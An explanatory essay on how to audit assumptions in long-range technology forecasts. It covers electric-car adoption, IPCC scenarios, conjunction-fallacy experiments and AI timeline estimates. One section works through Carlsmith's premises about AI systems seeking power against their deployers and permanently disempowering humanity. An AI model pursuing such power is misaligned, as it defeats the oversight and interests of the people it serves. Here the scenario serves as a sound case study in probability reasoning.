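# Stated assumptions and asserted outcomes in long-range technology forecasts, and how to audit them

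## What it means for a forecast to state its assumptions

A long-range technology forecast is a claim about what will happen with a technology, or how likely it is to happen, several years to several decades ahead. Governments, companies and research institutes publish such forecasts about energy supply, greenhouse gas emissions, the spread of new machines and artificial intelligence. People have to act on them long before anyone can check whether they came true. A grid operator, for example, may have to decide this year which power lines to build for the electric cars of 2040. Readers deciding how far to trust a forecast therefore have to look at how the forecaster reached it.

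Some forecasters publish the numbers they started from and the rule that turns those numbers into a conclusion, so anyone who doubts a number can substitute another. Other forecasters give an *asserted outcome*, a predicted result without any rule by which a reader could derive it. They usually add a story about how it might come about. The story may be well informed and may turn out to be right, but it gives a reader who disagrees no way to recalculate the result. Psychologists have also found that added detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable.

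### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

The words "forecast", "projection" and "scenario" are often used interchangeably, but they differ in how much they commit the author to. A *forecast* is a claim that something will happen, or will happen with some probability. A *projection* is a claim only that a result holds if certain conditions hold. For example, it might give the path emissions will take if population and fuel prices follow specified paths. The author need not believe that the conditions will hold. CEOS's *Climate Projection*, a glossary entry from an international committee on earth observation satellites, makes the same distinction, describing projections as dependent on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realised". A *scenario* describes one possible course of events, with or without a probability.

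A projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely", according to *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the Data Distribution Centre of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. When an author does this, the numbers stay the same, but the author now also claims that the conditions will hold. A headline writer who drops the "if" makes the same claim on the author's behalf.

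Modellers use "scenario" in a second sense. In one entry in the glossary of openmod, a network of energy modellers, a scenario is a dataset, and changing any parameter creates a new one. By this definition, one spreadsheet can produce a thousand scenarios without any narrative.

### One prediction, asserted and then derived

The prediction that half of new cars will be electric by 2035 (an invented example) is, on its own, an asserted outcome. The forecaster might add that batteries keep getting cheaper, that cities are closing their centres to petrol engines, and that filling stations will seem old-fashioned to teenagers by 2035. These details make the prediction easier to picture, but they don't explain why the year is 2035 rather than 2031 or 2039.

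Now suppose the forecaster says instead that electric cars made up 20% of new sales in 2025, and that the odds of a new car being electric grow by a factor of 1.15 every year. Odds are the share divided by the remainder, so 20% corresponds to 20/80, or 0.25, and a half share corresponds to odds of 1. Ten years of growth multiply the starting odds by 1.15^10, which is about 4.05, and 0.25 × 4.05 is about 1. So electric cars reach half of sales in 2035. (Working with odds keeps the share below 100% however long the growth lasts, and produces the familiar S-shaped curve.)

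The general form of an explicit forecast is

*y = f(x; s)*

where *y* is the outcome, *x* the inputs, *s* the structure of the model and *f* the calculation that leads from them to the outcome. An *input*, also called a parameter, is a quantity that the forecaster feeds in; here the inputs are the starting share and the growth factor. A *structural assumption* is a choice about the form of the model, such as the shape of a curve or which causes to include. Here it is the rule that the odds grow by the same factor every year. With starting odds *o* and growth factor *g*, the calculation is

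*year = 2025 + ln(1/o) / ln(g)*

The forecaster who merely asserts the outcome supplies *y* and nothing else. With the whole expression in hand, a reader can start changing things.

| What the reader changes | Year in which half of new cars are electric |
|---|---|
| Nothing (20% share in 2025, factor 1.15) | about 2035 |
| Growth factor 1.10 | about 2039 |
| Growth factor 1.25 | about 2031 |
| Starting share 15% | about 2037 |
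| 40% of buyers will never switch | about 2041 |

The last row changes the structure of the forecast by assuming that 40% of buyers will never go electric. The factor of 1.15 then applies to the ratio of electric buyers to those who might still switch. That ratio has to rise from 20:40 to 50:10, a tenfold increase, which takes about sixteen and a half years. If half of all buyers will never switch, the share never reaches 50%, whatever the growth factor. The original curve assumes that everyone is persuadable, though the forecaster may not have noticed making that assumption.

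A *driving variable* is an input or structural choice whose plausible alternatives would change the conclusion. If growth factors of 1.10 and 1.25 are both plausible, the growth factor is a driving variable for "half by 2035", because that prediction is false at 1.10. It is not a driving variable for "half by 2045", which holds in every row of the table. Identifying a forecast's driving variables therefore requires specifying the conclusion first. In a model with more than a few inputs, it also requires sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the result changes when the inputs change.

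A derived forecast lets readers identify which assumption they disagree with, and often lets them test it early. Two people who disagree about 2035 can find that their disagreement is over whether a factor should be 1.10 or 1.15. Those factors imply different shares by 2028, about 25% and 27.5%, which they can check against sales figures. The derivation doesn't make the forecast more likely to be true than an asserted one, since the 1.15 may itself be a guess.

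A forecaster who is unsure of the growth factor can attach probabilities to its possible values, and the forecast's mode and median can then differ. Suppose the forecaster gives a 40% chance to 1.25, 25% to 1.15 and 35% to 1.10. The corresponding dates, 2031, 2035 and 2039, have the same probabilities. The *mode*, the single most probable date, is 2031. The *median*, the date by which the chance reaches one half, is 2035, since the chance is 40% by 2031 and 65% by 2035. "The most likely year is 2031" correctly describes this forecast, but it doesn't mean "probably by 2031", because the forecaster gives a 60% chance to a later date.

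### When has a forecaster exposed a driving variable?

To state an assumption, a forecaster must name the variable, give it a value or a range, and let readers trace how a different value would change the conclusion. "Continued policy support" names a variable but gives no value. "Battery prices will fall 8% a year" does both, but unless the forecaster explains how prices affect sales, a reader who expects 4% can't work out how the sales forecast for 2035 would change.

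A story in plain prose can meet all three conditions. Suppose, in another invented example, that an electric car costs 25% more than the comparable petrol model in 2025, that the gap shrinks by two and a half percentage points a year, and that half of buyers choose electric in the year the gap disappears. That puts the date at 2035, and a reader who expects the gap to shrink by five points a year can see that it becomes 2030. The assumption that half of buyers choose electric once prices are equal is crude, but it is stated openly.

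A model with public code can still fail to state its assumptions if the variable that matters is in a line nobody documented. Something similar happened with the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* of 2000, a large and unusually well-documented set of projections of greenhouse gas emissions. The report had to convert currencies to add up incomes across countries, and it departed from the usual statistical convention because price levels in rich and poor countries were expected to converge as incomes did. *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios* (Schenk and Lensink, 2007) points out that the report did not explain this method and that an explanation appeared only years later. By then two outside critics had attacked the currency conversion and the dispute had reached *The Economist*.

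Publishing an input also lets others challenge it. Schenk and Lensink calculated growth rates from the income figures the IPCC had published for the same scenarios, and found that several had income per person in some regions growing by more than 3% a year for a century. They observe that, historically, growth had not exceeded 3% a year even over half a century. They may or may not be right that this makes the scenarios implausible, since poor countries catching up could break the record, but they could not have raised the objection without the published figures.

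### The definition of the outcome is an assumption too

Assumptions can enter *y = f(x; s)* through *y* as well as through *x* and *s*, but those in *y* are easier to miss. For example, "half of new cars will be electric" doesn't specify which countries count, whether a plug-in hybrid is an electric car, or whether sales must reach half for one month or a full year. Each choice changes the date, even with the same growth factor.

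The largest documented effect of this kind in AI forecasting comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked in two ways when machines would surpass people at all work. For "high-level machine intelligence", 1,714 respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For "full automation of labor", 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

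These are medians in the sense above, except that Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves and took the year in which the average crosses 50%, rather than taking the middle of everyone's individual dates. The 2023 answers are out of date as a guide to what researchers think now, but the 69-year gap between the two forecasts is still of interest. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the second date should come no later than the first. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years, so the result was not limited to one sample.

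Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. They note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the question about occupations followed a series about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) offer further guesses: respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking of occupations but not tasks, or they may have been thinking about adoption despite the instruction. So the survey cannot separate the effect of the definition from other influences on the answers. The format of the question alone had a large effect. Respondents who had to name the year for a given probability put even odds of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who had to name the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

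Much of the public argument about AI dates has a milder form of this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, separates three events that people treat as one when they discuss the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across a wide range of work. First, a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Later it goes into widely used products, and later still it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

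Sarma and colleagues misread a definition when they describe the survey's estimate for full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. The wording of the question excluded that requirement. Since even specialists writing about definitions can make this mistake, it is worth checking the original question whenever a date seems surprising. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that people with similar training, the same data and the same definition of AGI still often disagree about when it will arrive.

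### The dispute over probabilities for scenarios

A forecaster can state every assumption and still decline to say how likely the result is. People have disagreed since at least 2001 about whether this is a virtue or an evasion, and the practice is older than the disagreement.

The usual starting point is Herman Kahn, the military strategist who founded the Hudson Institute. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) ranks the 1967 book that Kahn wrote with Anthony Wiener among the most famous products of professional futurism. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn 1967), a text adapted from that book, defines scenarios as attempts to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". The author starts with the situation and then looks for a path to it. This is sensible for a planner who wants to understand how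 a small war could grow into a large one, and the planner doesn't need a probability, because the aim is to find the places where the sequence could be stopped. But the same method can make an asserted outcome look better supported than it is, because a reader may take the existence of a path as evidence that the outcome will happen.

The IPCC's scenarios of 2000 were far more explicit. The IPCC wrote four storylines about population, economic growth and technology, and ran them through six models to get 40 scenarios of future emissions. It deliberately left out new climate policies and outlying "surprise" and "disaster" cases. The IPCC's Working Group III, which covers ways of cutting emissions, said in 2001 that one of the aims had been to document inputs and assumptions extensively. The scenarios were given no probabilities because, according to *2.2 Scenarios* in the same 2001 assessment,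 the long-range future of the world is too indeterminate for anyone to attach a rigorous probability to a set of driving assumptions.

Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected in *Nature* that May. According to van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, he argued that policymakers have to weigh risks, which depend on both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. If experts didn't estimate the likelihood, he argued, the users of the scenarios would have to, and their subjective estimates would be worse than those of experts who understand the models.

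Two members of the scenario team, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in the same journal in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. They said that social systems differ fundamentally from the natural systems for which scientists usually estimate probabilities, and that expert numbers produced in ignorance would hide the uncertainty. They also argued that the inputs depend on each other. Zero economic growth does not go with rapid technological change, for instance, so a modeller who draws each input separately from its own range will generate worlds that make no sense. Schneider answered the point about social systems by saying that scientists often have to estimate probabilities for things they cannot measure, in nature as well as in society.

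Schneider was proved right almost immediately that users would invent their own probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that Wigley and Raper, who wanted a probability range for future warming, gave the scenarios equal likelihood. That is also a probability judgement, and a strange one, because under equal weights a storyline becomes more probable when modellers write more versions of it. More recently, the EDHEC Climate Institute presented a method for assigning probabilities to climate scenarios, arguing that investors and regulators need them and that the standard scenarios generally lack them. But users' need for probabilities doesn't show that experts can supply good ones, so Grubler and Nakicenovic's doubts about that still stand.

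Van Vuuren and colleagues took a middle position, accepting the storylines as given and estimating probabilities only within each. Global economic growth this century is hard to predict, but assuming rapid globalisation makes it easier by narrowing the range of growth rates, and also makes some rates of technological change more plausible than others. They drew inputs from these narrower ranges for 750 runs of an energy model and found that, without climate policy, cumulative carbon emissions over the century could range from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes. Part of that spread came from differences between the storylines and part from the inputs within them. The method does not predict which storyline the world will follow, and the ranges rest on expert judgement. Van Vuuren and colleagues concede this and add that any method for exploring the future involves some educated guesswork, but they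 argue that theirs makes the arbitrary choices somewhat more explicit.

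## Why a detailed story can seem more likely than it is

Forecasters who assert an outcome usually supply a story with it, and every detail they add is one more thing that has to come true. Under the *conjunction rule* of probability theory, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. For example, half of new cars might be electric by 2035 because batteries became cheap, because cities banned petrol engines, or for some reason nobody has thought of yet. A forecast that batteries will become cheap *and* half of new cars will be electric is wrong if electric cars reach that share without cheap batteries. Adding a detail makes a forecast less likely to be right unless the detail is certain to be true whenever the outcome happens, even if it makes the outcome easier to understand.

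### Ten steps at 90% each

Suppose a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. So even though each step looks likely, the story as a whole will be false about two times in three.

Steps in a real story are rarely independent, and correlation can move the answer a long way. If the same 10% of possible futures spoil every step, the whole story has a 90% chance. If each step fails in a different 10% of futures, the failures use up all the futures there are, and the story can't come true at all. For an intermediate case, imagine a government programme with an 80% chance of keeping its political backing. With backing, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and without it 58% of the time. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, since 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.9, but the chance of all ten is now

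*0.8 × 0.98^10 + 0.2 × 0.58^10 ≈ 65%*

To multiply correctly when steps are correlated, a forecaster has to use conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened:

*P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)*

In the government example, someone who has watched nine steps succeed should give the tenth about a 98% chance, because nine successes are strong evidence that the programme has backing. If each of the forecaster's ten 90% figures is already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%, however closely the steps are linked.

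Long scenarios involve many more choices than this. In an overview of scenario planning for AI, the research group Convergence Analysis describes a paper by Kilian and colleagues that lists 14 uncertain features of AI's development, with 47 possible values in total. These values can be combined into 15,116,544 scenarios. Many of the combinations make no sense and the rest aren't equally likely, but an author who chooses a value for each feature is still describing a tiny part of what could happen.

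### Experiments on added detail

Readers don't seem to lower their probability estimates as a story gains details. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students were asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy* and proposed that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match.

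Statistical training only partly prevented the error. Doctoral students in decision science made it as often as anyone else when the two statements were mixed into a list of eight. In a more transparent version of the question, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it.

The same paper includes an experiment on professional forecasters. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman recruited 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the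 invasion and suspension together, so the more demanding prediction was rated more than three times as probable. The effect was smaller for a question about American oil consumption. Forecasters gave a 30% fall in 1983 a probability of 0.22%, and gave the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices a probability of 0.36%.

No forecaster saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves, and we can't tell from the result which group was closer to the truth. Perhaps the people who saw only the suspension didn't think of Poland and guessed too low, while the story alerted the others to a real possibility. But anyone who accepts 0.47% for the story has to accept at least 0.47% for the suspension, whatever its cause. A reader who sees only the story has no way of noticing whether their estimates meet this requirement.

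How much detail a story has matters less than whether the detail supplies a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men. Of the students, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., 29% made the same error. The two versions contain the same amount of information, but only Mr F.'s own age helps to explain his heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people start with the easier question of how likely the effect would be given the cause, then adjust too little for the chance that the cause never occurs. Stories about technology contain many such causes. A reader who agrees that a breakthrough in batteries would transform the car market may come to expect the transformation without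 asking how likely the breakthrough is.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited*, argued that much of this isn't an error. In everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and a listener who has just heard a long description of Linda will reasonably assume that it's relevant to the question. If the students understood the question that way, they gave a sensible answer about what makes a good story. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also pointed out that most people answer correctly when asked how many women out of a given number fit each description. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect in one version of the heart attack problem, where 65% of students made the error when estimating percentages and 25% when estimating how many of 100 men. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting helps people see that one group is part of the other, whereas Hertwig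 and Gigerenzer thought that it removes the ambiguity of "probable".

The ambiguity probably accounts for part of the Linda result. It is a weaker explanation for an experiment in which students bet on sequences of dice rolls and the word "probability" never appeared. With $25 at stake, 65% chose a sequence that could win only if a shorter one on offer also won. The forecasters in Istanbul marked their answers on a percentage scale, so they are also unlikely to have read the question as one about plausibility.

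### Imagining an outcome

A story can also make an outcome seem more likely by getting people to picture it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it as more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, found that people who imagined being arrested, or winning a contest, came to think it more likely to happen to them. They also studied householders who were about to be offered cable television. About 20% of those who heard a description of its benefits later subscribed, compared with 47% of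 those asked to imagine enjoying them.

Koehler (1991) reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. He argues that to explain or imagine something, a person has to temporarily treat it as true, which leads them to interpret the evidence to fit and stop looking for alternatives. The effect weakens when people also have to imagine a different outcome. This suggests reading several competing stories, though doing so has a side effect.

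In scenario exercises for *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) asked forecasters to consider the possible futures of Canada, including whether Quebec would secede, and of Japan. They gave probabilities to broad outcomes, then to more specific possibilities within them, and their probabilities ended up adding to more than 100%. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives secession a 20% chance, then considers four separate routes to it, finds each fairly plausible, and gives each 10%. The forecaster's total for secession is now 40%, and the probabilities add up to more than 100% unless the forecaster lowers the chance that Canada stays together. Tetlock found that the experts most affected were the ones he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and are otherwise the better forecasters. They were good at imagining how things might happen, and they gave each possibility some probability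 without lowering the probability of anything else.

### What stories are good for

Many scenario writers would reply that they never meant to estimate probabilities. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, addressed a different problem. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the range is usually far too narrow. In his experiments, working through scenarios led people to widen their ranges. A story makes a neglected possibility feel more likely than it is, which is the same inflation that Tetlock observed, but this can improve the judgment of a manager who had been treating that possibility as impossible. Schoemaker described this as using one bias to counteract another.

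Wack (1985), who had led scenario work at the oil company Shell, wanted to change the assumptions managers took for granted. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* he recounted how, in the years before the 1973 oil shock, his team wrote a scenario of the future many colleagues expected, in which oil stayed cheap and plentiful. The team found that this future needed three miracles at once. Exploration had to go extraordinarily well, the producing countries had to be happy to run down their reserves at whatever rate consumers wanted, and nothing could go wrong anywhere, because there would be no spare capacity to cover an interruption. Here the added detail made an outcome seem *less* likely, because it showed managers that what they had treated as a single assumption depended on several separate conditions.

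The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) argues for doing the same with proposals about AI. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop over a few years. It wants people who propose a policy to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, asking "what happens next?" at each step. It argues that many proposals fail this test. "Beat China in the race to AGI", for example, doesn't specify what happens after the victory. The United States might try to sabotage the Chinese programmes, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while China catches up. Someone who proposes retraining displaced workers, which sounds sensible because it has accompanied earlier waves of automation, would have to write a story in which AI takes over all office work, and say which jobs the retrained workers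 move into and how long it will be before AI can do those as well.

As an example, the group describes writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The group then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story, and says this changed which policies it now considers urgent. An abstract argument for a pause could have run to many pages without anyone noticing the gap.

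The group also tests whether each actor in the story has already done everything that serves its interests. A country that signs an agreement while racing for an advantage, for instance, will probably look for ways around it. One reader objected that leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be less realistic than one in which someone doesn't. The AI Futures Project allows for this but wants the author to give a reason whenever an actor doesn't follow its incentives, which at least makes a hidden assumption about the actor explicit.

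Scenarios can be useful in ways that are consistent with the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman thought they were useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to them as a main tool for judging probability. The AI Futures Project similarly compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should insist on seeing but which isn't enough to win the contract. If a proposal's supporters try hard and can't write one believable story in which it works, that counts heavily against it. Writing such a story shows only that success is possible, and a skilled writer can make most things seem possible. The group also concedes that readers can't tell from a scenario which parts its authors are confident about, because events aren't given probabilities (such as a 38% chance that the United States nationalizes AGI),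 and that authors may come to overrate a future because they have spent so long picturing it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting a story into steps, putting a probability on each and multiplying is an obvious remedy for overrating the story, but it can lead people to underrate it instead. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this error the *multiple-stage fallacy* in 2016. His example was a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to a little under 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. On Silver's figures, Trump's chance of passing the last two should then have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

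Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind numbers like these. People multiply the probabilities they would give each stage today, when they should estimate each one on the assumption that all the earlier stages have succeeded. If Trump had won four stages, he was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed in August, just as nine successes in the government example point to a programme with solid backing. People also overlook other routes to the same result. And they are reluctant to give a stage 95%, so a sceptic can push the probability of almost anything towards zero by listing more stages.

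The example is weaker evidence than it looks that Silver's 2% was too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. The markets contradict the odds Silver implied for the last two stages, given that Trump had passed the first four. Yudkowsky also advised against the whole style of reasoning. That advice is hard to justify, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. He had held up Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics will work as an egregious case. Kaufman answered that his probabilities *were* conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had been useful to them, before anyone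 called it a fallacy. Some good forecasters use it routinely, but that doesn't show whether it makes their forecasts more accurate.

Readers who judge a story by how believable it feels as a whole tend to overestimate its probability, while those who break it into parts and give each one a cautious, middling probability may well underestimate it.

### A test case: Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2022) knew about both dangers when he estimated, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the chance that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He was a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy when he first released the report in April 2021. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, that make plans to pursue goals, and that understand what power over people would let them do. He gives each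 premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
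| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to 5%, and thought he might add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. His low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Because he published the numbers, a reader can update them. Someone who thinks recent progress has made the first premise almost certain can set it to 100%, which raises the result to about 8%.

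In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares accused Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that if someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, the answer tends towards 1 in 2^*n*, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Soares also thought that Carlsmith had broken the wrong side of the question into steps. One could just as well list what humanity needs in order to *survive*, such as enough time, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Assigning these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give a 22.5% chance of survival.

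Carlsmith had already tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and it also came to about 5%. This is weaker support than it appears, because he had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions. Soares's figures are more informative. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. He guessed that using six premises would lower his estimate, and it fell by eight points to about 69%, even though he was watching for the effect. But he and Carlsmith were more than seventy points apart on the same three premises. Most of that gap must come from their views about AI, unless Carlsmith's middling numbers are themselves a product of the habit Soares describes.

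In reply, Carlsmith argued that some claims really are conjunctive and should be broken into parts, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He had made a related point in discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he said that refusing to split a claim can hide how much it depends on. He thought the split should follow the divisions an argument actually has. If one underlying fact would make several steps likely together, that fact should be a premise itself. For Trump's nomination, that might have been whether he was an unusually effective campaigner. Carlsmith also objected to the survival argument because humanity might not need all three things on Soares's list, so multiplying their probabilities gives too low a figure.

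Carlsmith did partly accept one correlation. Soares thought that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to do far worse, and Carlsmith said he had been considering changing his fifth premise for that reason. Raising the probability of that premise from 40% to 80% would double the overall probability to about 10%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report putting his overall probability above 10%. He didn't break the new figure down by premise, so it's unclear whether he had decided that the steps were more closely linked or had become more worried about AI.

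## How an explicit forecast turns inputs into a date

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises to get an overall probability. The electric-car forecast instead gave the year in which a growing quantity reached a threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the same kind of rule to AI in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report usually known as Biological Anchors. The report estimated when someone would be able to afford the computation needed to train *transformative AI*, meaning a system that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

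Cotra's median was about 2050, which is now only of historical interest. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computation centred on the 2030s. In late 2026, several prominent forecasters expect AGI before 2030. Cotra's report is still worth examining because she published her inputs, and later data have shown which were wrong.

### How much computation would it take?

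Forecasters count computation in arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 of them. Nobody knew how many a transformative system would take, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide in six ways, which she called anchors.

Four of the anchors start from the brain's speed, which she put at about 10^15 operations a second. She assumed that an artificial system would need ten times as many, or 10^16. Running such a system was already possible. As Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 article on his blog, a supercomputer in Japan could do 10^17. Training it is far more expensive, because the system has to process an enormous number of examples. Cotra's formula was

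*training computation = F × H × K·P^α*

Here *F* is the number of operations per second of experience, and *K·P^α* is the number of examples needed to train a network with *P* parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. She took *P* to be about 3 × 10^14, assuming that the ratio of computation to parameters would stay roughly the same as in existing networks. With *α* at about 0.8, a network of that size would need around 10^13 examples. *H* is the *effective horizon*, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. This could be a second for a system learning to predict the next word, or years for one learning to plan a research project.

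Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and divided it into three anchors. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium horizon from there to about 12 days, and the long horizon from there to 32 years. The middle of the medium range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 3 × 10^4 seconds, or nine hours. Multiplying the central values gives 10^16 × 3 × 10^4 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^33 operations. Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of central values, and her median for the medium-horizon anchor was about ten times higher.

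The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. The other two anchors don't use the formula. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in the 32 years it takes to reach peak productivity, which is about 10^24 operations at 10^15 a second. Cotra thought that number far too low, partly because AI systems learn less efficiently than children do. GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. She therefore centred the anchor about a thousand times higher. For the evolution anchor, she estimated the total computation performed by animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared. She assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm, performing 10^4 operations a second, and that about 10^21 were alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds,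 that comes to 10^41 operations.

| Anchor | Median operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgement and explained each one. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because companies could already afford training runs nearly that large, and if so little computation were enough, one of them would probably have built a transformative system and profited from it. For the same reason, she ruled out anything below 10^23 operations and lowered the probability of everything from there up to 10^27. She thought it about 80% likely that the amount of computation implied by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but could see how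 someone else might put this closer to a third.

The weights, added from the top, total 35% before the medium-horizon anchor and 65% with it included. The halfway point therefore falls in the middle of that anchor, at roughly 3 × 10^34 operations. This figure is approximate because the distributions overlap. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander says that removing all the other anchors barely changes the model's estimates.

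### From operations to years

Three more inputs determine when someone could afford that much computation. According to the research group Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. She also expected *algorithmic progress*, the discovery of methods that get the same result from less computation, to halve the requirement every two to three years, again up to a limit.

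These are yearly growth factors of about 1.41 for spending, 1.32 for price and 1.3 for algorithms, which multiply to roughly 2.4. The product is the yearly growth in *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it.

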